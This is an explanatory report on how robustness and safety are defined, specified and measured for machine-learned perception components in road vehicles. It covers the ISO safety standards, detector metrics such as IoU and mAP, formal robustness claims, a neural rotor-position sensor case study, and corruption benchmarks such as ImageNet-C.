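# Robustness, resilience and data-related risk in safety-critical perception systems

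## Learned perception and how its safety is assessed

A perception component is the part of an automated machine that turns sensor data into a description of the machine's surroundings. In a car, it takes in camera frames, radar returns or laser distance measurements and outputs the kind, position and size of each nearby object. Developers now mostly build such components by machine learning. They collect labelled images and adjust the parameters of a model, usually a deep neural network, until its outputs match the labels, instead of writing rules for recognising a pedestrian. Because a wrong output can lead to a collision, the people who build and approve these machines want to know whether the component keeps performing acceptably when its inputs vary (robustness), whether the whole system stays safe when they vary too much (resilience), and whether the data used to develop the model was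 adequate.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a report for the British standards body BSI, works through the example of a camera-based detector of road signs, mainly stop signs, in a self-driving car. A pre-processing step evens out the light level of each video frame, removes sensor noise and resizes the image. It may also reject a frame that is too dark or too noisy, which can put the vehicle into a safe state. The model then draws a box around each object it finds, stored as four coordinates, and a classifier labels the contents of each box from a list of traffic signs. The boxes and labels are combined with information from other channels in an object database, which tracks each object and estimates its location and trajectory. A decision component uses this database to command the actuators, so the car brakes in response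 to database entries rather than single frames. A wrong label or position can cause the database to omit a real object, include one that does not exist or record a real one in the wrong place, and any of these errors may create a hazard.

### Examples in place of a specification

Conventional safety-critical software starts from a written specification, and engineers check each stage of the work against it. It is easy to specify that the sign detector must find stop signs, but hard to specify which images contain one. A colour frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels holds about 6.2 million brightness values. If each can take 256 levels, the number of possible frames has some 15 million digits, so nobody can list all those that contain a stop sign. A rule such as "red octagon, white letters" misses a faded sign half hidden by a branch and produces a false detection on an advertising board.

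In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) ask, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" They cite evidence that rules capture such human categories only in part and that examples have to supply the rest. They also see this as a reason to use machine learning, because a function that nobody can write down may have to be learned. But the older safety standards assume that a component's behaviour is fully specified, and here it is not. Training does not solve this problem, because a trained model is correct on its training set almost by construction, and good results on those images are therefore little evidence of how it will perform on others.

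The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the data as the specification, which will always be incomplete because no team can collect every combination of inputs. Safety between the collected examples depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between two training images should produce an answer between their labels. Some learning algorithms have difficulty meeting this assumption.

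Part of the gap can still be closed in words. Salay and colleagues suggest partial specifications, for example that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, which developers can use to filter out false detections. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, takes the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" and shows how much it leaves open: which characteristics make a pedestrian, at what distance and how far hidden the system must still find one, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate. He then writes the safety requirement as a contract:

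for every input *i*: A(*i*) ⇒ G(*i*, M(*i*))

Here M is the learned system together with its post-processing, A the assumptions about the operating conditions, and G the guarantees that the output must meet whenever the assumptions hold. For example, G might require a box to lie close enough to the sign, without specifying its exact position. Proving that G holds for every input is infeasible in practice, so Burton instead requires it to hold for a stated minimum proportion of the inputs that satisfy A, weighted by how often each occurs in operation. The weights are the weak point of this approach because nobody has a complete distribution of what a car will meet on the road, and any failure rate measured on a sample only approximates the rate in traffic.

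### Hazards without a fault

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality. ISO (2022) defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Sudden braking on a clear motorway is an example. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. Needless braking carries little risk on an empty street at walking pace, but a great deal in dense traffic at 120 km/h.

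Machine learning defines risk differently. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that typical training gives every example the same weight. Training therefore accounts for how often situations occur in the data, but not for how severe an error would be, unless developers weight some errors more heavily or show the model more of the dangerous cases.

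The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. The National Academies give the example of a system restricted to freeways, in daytime and good weather. An ODD describes conditions coarsely and in human terms. An entry such as "light rain" does not specify how rain changes the pixels, and Abrecht and colleagues argue that no amount of added detail would do so.

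A *functional insufficiency* is a weakness in a system's specification or performance that can contribute to hazardous behaviour even though nothing has broken. In one of ISO's examples, a system cannot process an uncommon road sign because the developers left it out of the specification. Such a weakness may have no effect for years, until a *triggering condition*, a specific circumstance on the road, activates it. In another ISO example, an automatic emergency braking system misidentifies a road sign on a highway as a vehicle ahead, and brakes. The insufficiency is the low accuracy of perception, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the misidentification, perhaps an odd viewing angle.

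### What each standard covers

A missed stop sign could fall under any of three ISO documents, depending on its cause. If a memory fault corrupted the frame, the functional safety standard, ISO 26262, applies. It covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, whether caused by random hardware failures or systematic mistakes in hardware and software, and assumes that the function is safe when it works as intended. Engineers rate each hazard from A to D, and the rating determines how rigorous development has to be. For software, the standard relies more on prescribed methods than on failure rates. Salay and colleagues counted 75 such techniques and examined whether they carry over to learned components. Some, such as testing at boundary values, apply unchanged, while others need adapting. A few, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, do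 not apply to neural networks.

ISO 21448 applies when all the hardware and software work but low sun washes out a road sign. It covers unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies and from misuse that developers could reasonably foresee, such as a driver falling asleep while a driver-assistance system steers. It complements ISO 26262, and according to its introduction, these concerns are particularly relevant to machine learning.

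ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the AI elements themselves: the trained model, its data, its testing and its monitoring in use. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO already lists for revision, and it tailors and extends the other two standards without replacing them. Its scope is in one respect wider than that of ISO 21448, because it also applies to an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its own performance and does not perceive the road. It does not cover hazard analysis, which remains with the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle.

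That division of labour has drawn criticism. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the vehicle's risk criterion into measurable requirements for the AI component. According to the paper, this is not guaranteed for cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. In *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) object that developers get little guidance on using the three documents together and may duplicate work.

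### From a weakness in development to a hazard

ISO/PAS 8800 also contains a causal model of how insufficiencies arise in an AI system, which developers use to derive safety requirements and countermeasures. Scholz and colleagues summarize it as a chain in which sub-optimal development compromises a safety-related property of the AI model, the weakened property leads to erroneous outputs, and an erroneous output can become a hazard. For example, the sign detector's developers might gather few images taken in heavy rain, leaving the detector with poor robustness to rain. In a downpour, it might then draw no box around a stop sign, and the car could drive into the junction.

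An error in a model's output does not always lead to a safety-related failure. Abrecht and colleagues consider a road sign that requires the driver to stop but was absent from the training data. If the model mistakes it for a different sign that also requires stopping, the output is wrong but the car still stops. In Burton's scheme, steps after the model can also compensate for an error: plausibility checks, redundant calculations, or the suppression of outputs for inputs unlike the training data. The error becomes a safety-related failure only if these steps do not compensate for it sufficiently.

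Missed signs should be traced to their causes as well as counted, because the same miss can have unrelated origins. A detector may miss a stop sign because of an adversarial patch, which is a pattern designed to mislead the network, or because of a gap in the training data. Adversarial training may help against the patch, but it does not add the missing signs to the dataset.

The word "causal" suggests more certainty than engineers can usually achieve here. A sparse dataset makes errors more likely, but it doesn't explain a particular error the way a broken wire explains a dead lamp. Scholz and colleagues concede that AI insufficiencies often lack a clear deterministic cause, and Burton lists the poor explainability of model results among the limits on causal analysis. The causal model can therefore rarely establish that a particular missing image led to a particular missed sign, and is most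 useful for deciding where to look and which countermeasure suits each weakness.

### An argument instead of a checklist

In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO concedes that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or the product that would reduce the remaining risk to an acceptably low level. It cites the wide range of AI applications and the speed at which the technology changes. ISO instead sets out principles for a project-specific assurance argument, often called a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe in its stated context.

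Hawkins goes through the specification's obligations phase by phase. Developers must justify their choice of AI technology, analyse their datasets for insufficiencies that could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, and give every test case of an AI component a pass/fail criterion. But developers choose the figure in that criterion themselves and have to defend it.

Assessing such an argument is quite different from using the method tables of ISO 26262. There, an assessor can look up that graceful degradation, meaning continued operation with reduced function, is "highly recommended" for the two highest risk ratings and check whether the design includes it. An argument has to be judged on its reasoning, and two competent assessors may well disagree. However, this approach allows one document to cover both an engine controller and a pedestrian detector. Burton also expects that for many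 applications, developers will not find a convincing argument until they ask less of the learned system, by narrowing the situations it must handle or accepting that it will be unavailable more often.

### Scoring a detector

Much of the evidence for an object detector consists of scores on test images. The basic score, *intersection over union* (IoU), measures how well a predicted box fits the true box that a human annotator drew. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, the true box around a stop sign might measure 40 by 40 pixels, and the detector might draw a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The shared area is 30 × 40 = 1,200, the total area is 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000, and the IoU is 0.6. Testers set a threshold, often 0.5, above which a box with the right label counts as correct. At a threshold of 0.75, this box would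 count as a false detection and the sign as missed.

*Recall* is the share of real signs that the detector finds, and *precision* the share of its boxes that are correct. Both depend on how confident the model must be before a box counts, since detectors attach a confidence value to each. Take a test set with five stop signs, on which a detector draws six boxes, here in order of confidence:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
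|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.80 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.70 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.60 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.40 | yes | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

*Average precision* condenses the table into one number. It averages precision over all five signs, using the precision at the row where the detector found each sign and zero for the sign it never found: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) / 5 ≈ 0.68. *Mean average precision* (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all classes. If speed-limit signs scored 0.88, the mAP for the two classes would be 0.78. Conventions vary, and some benchmarks also average over several IoU thresholds, so an mAP is hard to interpret unless its convention is stated.

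Hawkins uses mAP for the stop-sign detector because it combines recall, precision and localisation in a single measure, but warns that developers must understand how each is reflected in the total. For instance, adding a hundred false boxes with confidence below 0.40 to the small example leaves average precision at 0.68, because no correct box ranks below them, but reduces precision over all boxes from 0.67 to about 0.04. Whether the car would brake for those false signs depends on the confidence threshold its developers choose, which mAP does not take into account. At a threshold of 0.65, the detector in the example finds three signs in five, and one in four of its boxes is false.

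mAP also does not measure whether the confidence values are accurate as probabilities. Burton lists this as a separate requirement, under which about 80% of detections with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Average precision depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving every value in the table would not change the score.

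## What robustness means

Detector scores such as recall and average precision describe performance on one fixed set of images, while robustness concerns how the detector behaves when the images change. Definitions of robustness in engineering standards differ on how much change a claim must cover, and on whether the model must keep its output stable or maintain its performance.

### Definitions in the standards

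ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), an overview of ways to assess neural networks, defines robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under ...". A note adds that these circumstances can include hardware failure and unusual input. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft of a later part in the same series, repeats this wording and takes its vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989, the general standard for AI terms. The draft went out for comment in December 2025 and may still change. It defines *stability* separately, as the ability to produce the same output under specified perturbations of the input (deliberate changes such as added noise).

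ISO/PAS 8800 takes its AI terms from ISO/IEC 22989, except where they conflict with safety-specific definitions. Scholz and colleagues paraphrase ISO/PAS 8800's definition of robustness as sustaining an acceptable level of performance despite "semantically insignificant yet reasonably expected variations in the input".

| Term and document | What must hold | Under which changes |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, ISO/IEC 24029 series | The system's own level of performance | Any circumstances |
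| Stability, draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 | The output itself | Specified perturbations of the input |
| Robustness, ISO/PAS 8800 (as paraphrased) | An acceptable level of performance | Expected variations that leave the meaning of the input unchanged |

Nobody can test a system under every possible circumstance. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of the term, argue that claims of universal robustness make little sense, because every model performs worse under some conditions of use. The stop-sign detector, for example, would fail in a town whose only stop signs were ones it misses. The assessment workflow in the ISO/IEC overview starts with a statement of goals, which must specify how robust the system needs to be. In practice, then, "any circumstances" means the circumstances on a list that somebody wrote. The wording in ISO/PAS 8800 reflects this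 limit, but engineers still have to decide which variations are reasonable to expect. Rain clearly is, but a stop sign that a storm has turned upside down is harder to classify.

### Four parts of a testable claim

Freiesleben and Grote break down a robustness claim into four parts. The *target* is what has to stay stable, and the *modifier* is what changes. The *domain* is the set of changes that the claim covers. This report calls it the perturbation range when the modifier is the model's input. The *tolerance* is how far the target may move. For example, a developer might claim that recall on stop signs (target) falls by at most two percentage points (tolerance) when the camera image (modifier) darkens by up to 40% (perturbation range).

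If any of these parts is missing, no test can settle the claim. Without a target, testers do not know whether to compare labels, boxes or recall. A box that shifts sideways may keep its label while its IoU drops below the threshold, so the same result passes on the label and fails on the box. The modifier matters because factors other than the images can also change. Freiesleben and Grote apply their scheme to all of development, including the choice of training data and the settings of the training algorithm. A detector may work well in the dark but behave quite differently after retraining on a slightly different sample of photographs.

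A robustness claim that gives no perturbation range cannot be confirmed, because there is always a darker image to try, or refuted, because the developer can dismiss any failure as too extreme to count. The claim also needs a tolerance, since hardly any application needs a perfectly stable target. Without a tolerance, nobody can say whether a fall in recall from 0.96 to 0.95 is a failure. The right level depends on the use, and Freiesleben and Grote would let the target change much less for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

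They also write the definition as a formula:

for every *m* in D: d(T, T | do(M) = *m*) ≤ α

T is the target, M the modifier (in Burton's contract, M is the model), D the range, d a measure of distance and α the tolerance. The notation do(M) = *m* comes from the study of causation and means that the tester sets the modifier to *m*, rather than looking for cases where it already had that value. For example, a tester who darkens a daytime photograph changes only its brightness. Photographs taken at night also differ from daytime ones in traffic, road type and headlights, so lower recall on them may have several causes.

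### A learned position sensor

Scholz and colleagues apply this scheme to a much simpler component than a camera. To control an electric motor, a controller needs to know the angle of the rotor, which a physical sensor normally measures. They replace that sensor with a neural network that estimates the sine and cosine of the angle from the motor's currents and voltages. Their version of the formula adds a probability:

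for every *m* in D: Pr( d(T, T | do(M) = *m*) ≤ α ) ≥ *p*

The new formula requires that, for every perturbation in the range, the output moves by no more than the tolerance with probability at least *p*, which Scholz and colleagues set at 0.95. The original formula allows no deviations beyond the tolerance, while the new one allows them on up to 5% of samples for each perturbation. A sensor that fails at one level of noise therefore does not meet the requirement, however well it does at other levels and however rare that level is in use. Burton's contract is more lenient here, because it weights inputs by how often they occur.

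The formula limits how often the output strays, but not how far or for how long. If 5% of the samples in one second stray, they could be scattered errors that the controller smooths out or one continuous error lasting 50 milliseconds. The difference could matter for this motor because Scholz and colleagues judged its system-level behaviour by a speed deviation of 2% and a persistence of 10 milliseconds.

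They used these two bounds to derive the tolerance. In simulations, they added constant offsets and random noise to the position estimate and observed how the motor's speed changed. For a range of loads, offsets between −10° and −5° were acceptable in at least 99.5% of cases. They chose a tolerance of ±3°, which they describe as conservative. All the offsets they report as acceptable lie outside that band, so the figure seems to rest on engineering judgement as well as the simulation.

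The perturbation limits for gain, bias and Gaussian noise came from the typical specifications of current sensors, and the other limits were plausible assumed values. A perturbation passed if more than 95% of the estimates stayed within 3° of the true position.

| Perturbation | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (input multiplied by a factor) | 0.95 to 1.05 | Passed |
| Bias (constant added to the input) | −0.667 to 0.667 | Can degrade within the range |
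| Gaussian noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.0133 | Passed |
| Series shift (currents and voltages displaced in time) | 0 to 8 time steps | Can degrade within the range |
| Short fault (value added to the input) | −0.1 to 0.1 | Passed |
| Omission (input set to zero) | 1 to 4 time steps, on 1% of the data | Passed |
| Constant fault (input frozen) | 1 to 8 time steps, on 1% of the data | Passed |

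Of the five passes, those for gain and noise are better evidence than the others, because those perturbations affect the whole signal. Omissions, constant faults and short faults altered only about 1% of the test samples. If the network was accurate on about 96% of the other 99%, and the effect of a fault did not outlast the fault, it would have passed the 95% threshold even if it was wrong on every altered sample. The network could therefore hardly fail these three tests. A more demanding test would count only the samples during and just after a fault.

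The failed tests are more useful to an engineer than the passed ones. Scholz and colleagues suggest adding systematic offsets to the training data to imitate sensor drift, and leaving any remaining bias to runtime monitoring. They play down the series shifts, which correspond to sampling intervals longer than real systems usually have. They may well be right, but this suggests that the stated range was too wide for its purpose, and an assessor would want a justification for narrowing it after a failure.

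The formula also doesn't match the experiment. As written, the formula describes stability, because it compares the output with its value before the perturbation, while the experiment measures performance by comparing the output with the true position. Suppose the rotor stands at 90°. A network that outputs 95° with and without noise satisfies the formula but fails the test. If it outputs 88° without noise and 92° with it, the 4° change violates the formula, but the network passes the test because both outputs are within 3° of the true position.

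The same scheme works for a modifier unrelated to the input. Before a trained network can run on a car's microcontroller, software tools convert it to a less precise number format and simplify it, and each step may alter its outputs. Scholz and colleagues allow a total error of 1° for this conversion, or about 0.017 in the sine and cosine values. In their test, more than 95% of the errors were below 0.005. The ISO/IEC draft likewise advises developers to check that the model still meets its robustness thresholds after such a change of arithmetic.

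### Listing what can happen to a camera image

The position sensor receives four numbers at each time step, and most of its perturbations have a single parameter whose limits an engineer can look up or estimate. A camera's data sheet gives the noise of its image chip, but not the effects of wet leaves, low sun or mud on the lens. These conditions affect some pixels more than others. Fog weakens the contrast of a distant sign more than that of a near one, and a raindrop on the lens may blur the sign while leaving the rest of the frame sharp. ODD entries such as "light rain" are too coarse to specify these effects.

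ISO/IEC describe two ways to list perturbations. Developers can divide the intended domain into weather, lighting and road conditions, or they can work back from failures in the field to kinds of perturbation that nobody had thought of. The second method is needed because the first is likely to miss some. The draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations. Heavy rain usually brings dim light, spray from other vehicles and reflections on the road, and a detector that copes with each of these alone may fail when they coincide.

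Changes in a detector's output are also harder to measure than changes in an angle. The difference between two angles can be measured in degrees, and a simulation can show how an error of 3° affects the motor. A detector outputs a list of boxes, and there is no obvious way to measure the size of the change when a box disappears. The effect on the car depends on timing, because the object database may bridge one missing frame but not twenty. A tolerance for the detector therefore has to specify how many misses matter and in what sequence, as well as how well each box must fit.

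### Inside and outside the intended domain

In the draft, ISO/IEC divide robustness according to where the unusual input comes from. *In-domain robustness* concerns special conditions within the intended domain of use, including outliers and rare events. Their example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany, which should handle atypical input such as distant voices, a cheap microphone and English technical terms adopted into German. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness* concerns inputs and conditions that typically occur outside the intended domain, such as Austrian German. Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers shows users what to expect if they use it that way, but does not mean that its developers designed it for those speakers.

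For a stop-sign detector whose ODD excludes snow, a faded sign half hidden by a branch is an in-domain case, while a sign covered in fresh snow is an OOD case. Safety engineers have reason to test both, because snow may start to fall during a drive, and the car then has to rely on its detector at least until it has pulled over.

The draft uses "OOD" differently from a common usage in machine learning, where it describes an input unlike the training data. A faded sign may be missing from the training data even though the ODD includes it, which would make it OOD in the machine learning sense but not in the draft's. When a developer reports "OOD robustness", readers need to know whether the term refers to the training data or the ODD.

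Even within the draft, the line between in-domain and OOD robustness is not entirely clear. OOD robustness covers familiar inputs in different proportions as well as unfamiliar inputs, yet the draft explains robustness to distribution shift under in-domain assessment. ISO/IEC give the example of a recogniser meant for equal numbers of men and women whose actual users are 80% men. The example also shows how far maintained performance can differ from stable output. Suppose the recogniser gets 85% of men's sentences right and 95% of women's. Its overall score falls from 90% to 87% when the proportion of men rises to 80%, but a stability test would not detect the drop because the response to each recording is unchanged.

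### Hard cases

A model that always outputs "no pedestrian" is perfectly stable. It meets the probabilistic formula for any perturbation range, with a tolerance of zero and *p* equal to 1. Freiesleben and Grote call robustness trivial in such a case, because the modifier has no effect on the target. Requiring that performance be maintained, instead of that output be stable, does not exclude this model either. If pedestrians appear in 3% of frames, its accuracy is 97% and its recall is zero in sunshine, rain and darkness. To exclude it, developers must require an acceptable level of performance and measure that level by recall.

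A similar problem arises with a detector that is mediocre rather than useless. In tests that compare normal and unusual conditions, the ISO/IEC draft counts a system as robust if its performance drops by less than a threshold fixed in advance. With a threshold of five percentage points, a detector that finds 40% of stop signs in all weather passes, because its performance never drops. One that finds 98% in sunshine and 90% in rain fails, although it misses only 10% of signs in rain, compared with 60% for the first detector. Developers who follow the draft measure performance in both conditions and would notice the problem, but the pass rule uses only the difference. The "acceptable level" in ISO/PAS 8800 gives a more sensible result here. For a safety case, a minimum recall in each condition matters most. The drop is still worth reporting, because a large one suggests that the model relies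 on something that may be missing in the next, untested condition.

Fog poses a different problem when it is thick enough to hide a sign from every human observer. Under a strict stability requirement, the detector would have to guess where the sign was. The ISO/PAS 8800 definition avoids this because it covers only semantically insignificant variations, and fog that hides the sign is not one of them. When testers add artificial fog to clear photographs, the altered images keep the original labels, so someone has to decide at what density a sign no longer counts as visible. Excluding images with denser fog avoids counting it as an error when the model misses a sign nobody could see, but a car in such fog still has to stop at the junction, so safety depends on the resilience of the whole system.

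A very small change to an image can also change the correct output. On a distant speed-limit sign about 15 pixels high, an 80 and a 30 differ by only a few pixels. A model that still outputs 80 after those pixels change is stable but dangerously wrong. Heavy rain may alter millions of brightness values without changing the correct output. The number of pixels that change, or how much they change, is therefore a poor guide to whether the output should stay the same. ISO/IEC allow for this by asking developers to specify the expected response in advance where the test method requires it. That response may be an unchanged output or one that changes within limits. In an example from text analysis, adding a positive phrase to a review should raise the model's confidence that the review is positive, or at least not lower it much. A test set for road signs could likewise include pairs of images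 that differ only in the digits, with an unchanged output counted as a failure.

The draft also describes an expected behaviour called *reachability*, which is whether a system that acts on its own outputs can produce a sequence of them that leads it into one of a set of specified states. Testing for this reflects the danger on the road better than comparing single images, because a slight error may change the car's path and therefore its next view of the sign. However, ISO/IEC recommend statistical tests of reachability only where the space of outputs is small enough, since sampling can easily miss the few sequences that end badly.

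### Accuracy, generalisation and reliability

Accuracy is a level of performance, while robustness concerns how that level responds to a change. The same measurements, such as recall in dry weather and recall in rain, can serve as evidence for either. In their draft, ISO/IEC note that developers may compare performance on inputs with and without some feature simply to improve the design, and they distinguish this analysis from a robustness assessment by its purpose.

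*Generalisation* usually means low error on new data from the same distribution as the training data. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) attribute generalisation error to the training set being only a sample of the possible inputs. Even a model trained on a large, representative sample can lack robustness if conditions have changed since. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, mentions a model that has learned to treat grass as a sign of a cow. It may do very well on new photographs of cows in meadows but miss a cow on a road. Freiesleben and Grote regard generalisation as necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since a model cannot maintain performance it never had.

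Some researchers think current practice blurs this distinction. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that most evaluations measure robustness with task metrics such as accuracy, and so treat it as ordinary generalisation without a theoretical justification. The paper proposes a separate metric based on a theory of model validation. In a car, though, harm comes from missed signs and false detections, so any replacement metric would have to penalise a model that always answers "no pedestrian". A separate metric could accompany recall in a safety case but probably could not replace it.

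Reliability is the broadest of these terms. ISO/IEC (2024) list robustness as an attribute of reliability, along with maturity, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. For example, a stop-sign detector that keeps its recall in heavy rain is robust to rain, but it is still unreliable if the computer it runs on restarts every hour.

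## Measuring robustness to weather, noise and sensor faults

To measure a detector's robustness, testers choose perturbations that can occur in the operational design domain (ODD), apply each one to labelled images at set severity levels, and score the detector at every level. They then compare these scores with its score on the unaltered images and with a threshold.

### Choosing the perturbations

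Many things besides weather can degrade a camera image. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper without experiments that starts from a published list of thirty camera noise factors. The list covers manufacturing differences, ageing, wear and dirt from use, the environment, and interactions with the rest of the car, such as distortion by a curved windscreen. In the proposed method, experts on the sensor, the application and safety choose the factors that matter for the task and define a few states for each. They also record which factors occur together, as lens scratches and obstructions often do, so that they can leave out contradictory combinations.

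Combining the states within each of the five groups yields grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations. Testing all 252 is feasible, but it omits combinations across groups, such as an ageing lens in low light. Crossing all five grids would give about 80 million situations, and Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most critical ones to future work. Each safety requirement specifies the situations in which it must hold. For example, a detector might have to locate pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away under all the listed conditions.

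The scheme rates a lens scratch as "high" if it impairs object detection, so the outcome of a test at that level is known before it starts. A physical measure, such as the share of the lens affected, would avoid this circularity. The scheme also leaves out faults that only slow the camera or drop frames, because they do not alter the image. These faults still matter because the car's object database can bridge only a short gap in the images.

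### Corruption benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced a standard set of perturbations so that researchers could compare models. Their test set, ImageNet-C, takes photographs from ImageNet, a large collection for image classification, and alters them with 15 algorithms. Among these corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog and JPEG compression. Each has five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. The *corruption error* of a model for corruption *c* is

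CE(*c*) = Σₛ E(*s*, *c*) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(*s*, *c*)

E(*s*, *c*) is the share of images that the model misclassifies at severity *s*, and both sums run over the five levels. Dividing by the error of AlexNet, an older network, corrects for some corruptions being harder than others. The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of the 15 values.

ResNet-50, a later network, had an mCE of 76.7%, so it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. On clean photographs it made only 55% as many, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. To separate robustness from accuracy on clean images, Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a *relative* corruption error, subtracting each network's clean error from its corrupted errors before dividing. By this measure, robustness had hardly changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

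Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 corruptions to detectors. They define the *mean performance under corruption* (mPC) and the *relative performance under corruption* (rPC) as

mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σₛ P(*c*, *s*)

rPC = mPC / P_clean

P is average precision (AP), averaged here over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which makes the figures look low. One version of the detector Faster R-CNN was trained on the everyday photographs of the COCO dataset, another on copies repainted in the style of random paintings, and a third on both. Repainting keeps the shapes but replaces the textures.

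| Training images | AP on clean images | mPC | rPC | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% | 18.1 |
| Repainted | 21.5 | 14.1 | 66% | 7.4 |
| Both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 59% | 14.2 |

The detector trained on repainted images has the smallest drop, but it scores lower than the other two on both clean and corrupted images. A rule that allows a drop of at most ten points would accept this detector and reject the two better ones. The result differs on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, where training on repainted images raised mPC from 12.2 to 14.7 but reduced the clean score from 36.4 to 28.5.

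Neither benchmark is meant for models trained on its own corruptions, because both aim to measure how well a model performs under changes absent from its training data. A carmaker whose ODD includes rain, however, has good reason to train on rainy images. Its tests in rain then measure performance in a foreseen condition, so the results are not comparable with a benchmark score.

### What an average hides

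mCE and mPC give every corruption the same weight, however often it occurs on the road. A detector that scores 30 on fourteen corruptions and 2 on snow has an average of 28.1, and would rank above one that scores 27 on all fifteen. For a car that drives in winter, the second detector is clearly the better choice.

*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that the quality of a robustness estimate depends heavily on which corruptions the benchmark includes. It calls two corruptions overlapping when models that resist one tend to resist the other. Seven of the 15 standard corruptions are noise or blur. If these overlap strongly, a model that handles them well will score well overall, regardless of how it performs in fog.

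One remedy is to report the lowest score. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) does this for semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. Across the models tested, the score under the worst corruption tracked performance in real bad weather slightly better than the mean score did. However, the study used only the middle severity level, and the lowest score across 15 corruptions still does not cover any other condition. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 instead requires testers to evaluate each part of the domain against its own threshold.

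### Measures in the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3

The December 2025 draft describes five kinds of statistical measure. Voting on it closed in April 2026, according to Serbia's national standards body, and ISO lists a final draft as registered for formal approval.

| Measure | What testers determine | How they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Difference between scores in expected and unexpected conditions | Drop below a threshold |
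| Response to a targeted perturbation | Share of test cases in which the output does not respond as specified | Failure rate below a threshold |
| Separability | Estimated lower bound on the smallest change that alters the decision | Comparison between models only |
| Reliability engineering | Estimated probability that a robustness property is violated | Probability below a critical value |
| Curvature | How simple a shape the model's outputs form | Comparison between models only |

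The benchmark scores above measure performance drop, which requires labelled images. Tests of a model's response to a targeted perturbation can work without labels, because they compare the model's output before and after the change. A developer could add noise to thousands of unlabelled road scenes and count how often a stop sign disappears from the output. This count would leave out signs that the detector misses both with and without the noise.

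Separability estimates the smallest change to an input that would change the model's decision. Suppose the model's score for "stop sign" leads the next class by 0.6, and the lead can shrink by at most 0.2 for each unit of change in the image. Then the image must change by at least three units before the label changes. The method estimates the maximum rate at which the lead can shrink from samples, so the result is not a guarantee.

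Reliability engineering deals with rare failures. If one noisy version of an image in a million makes the model fail, simple random sampling needs millions of trials to find it. With *multi-level splitting*, testers keep the samples closest to failure, generate new ones near them and repeat. If a tenth of the samples reach each successive level and the sixth level is failure, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The draft also puts measures of uncertainty under this heading, including Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same image through the network several times, switches off random parts of the network each time, and treats a small spread in the results as a sign of robustness.

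Curvature analysis is based on the assumption that a robust model's outputs lie on a simple surface, so lower curvature is taken as a sign of robustness. ISO allows curvature and separability to be used only for comparing models, so neither can be used to set a pass mark.

For the other three, developers must set thresholds before the assessment. Under the draft, they should do this at the inception stage, when a project defines its objectives, and they must document their justification. If they have not set thresholds by then, they must do so during design, taking a baseline evaluation into account. During operation, they must test again with fresh data and the same thresholds. Setting thresholds early makes it harder to choose them to suit the finished model. Waiting until design makes this easier, because if the baseline is an early version of the same model, the thresholds may reflect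 what the model can do rather than what the car needs. ISO gives no numerical values and refers developers to the task, the context and good practice.

### Recognising a stop sign in time

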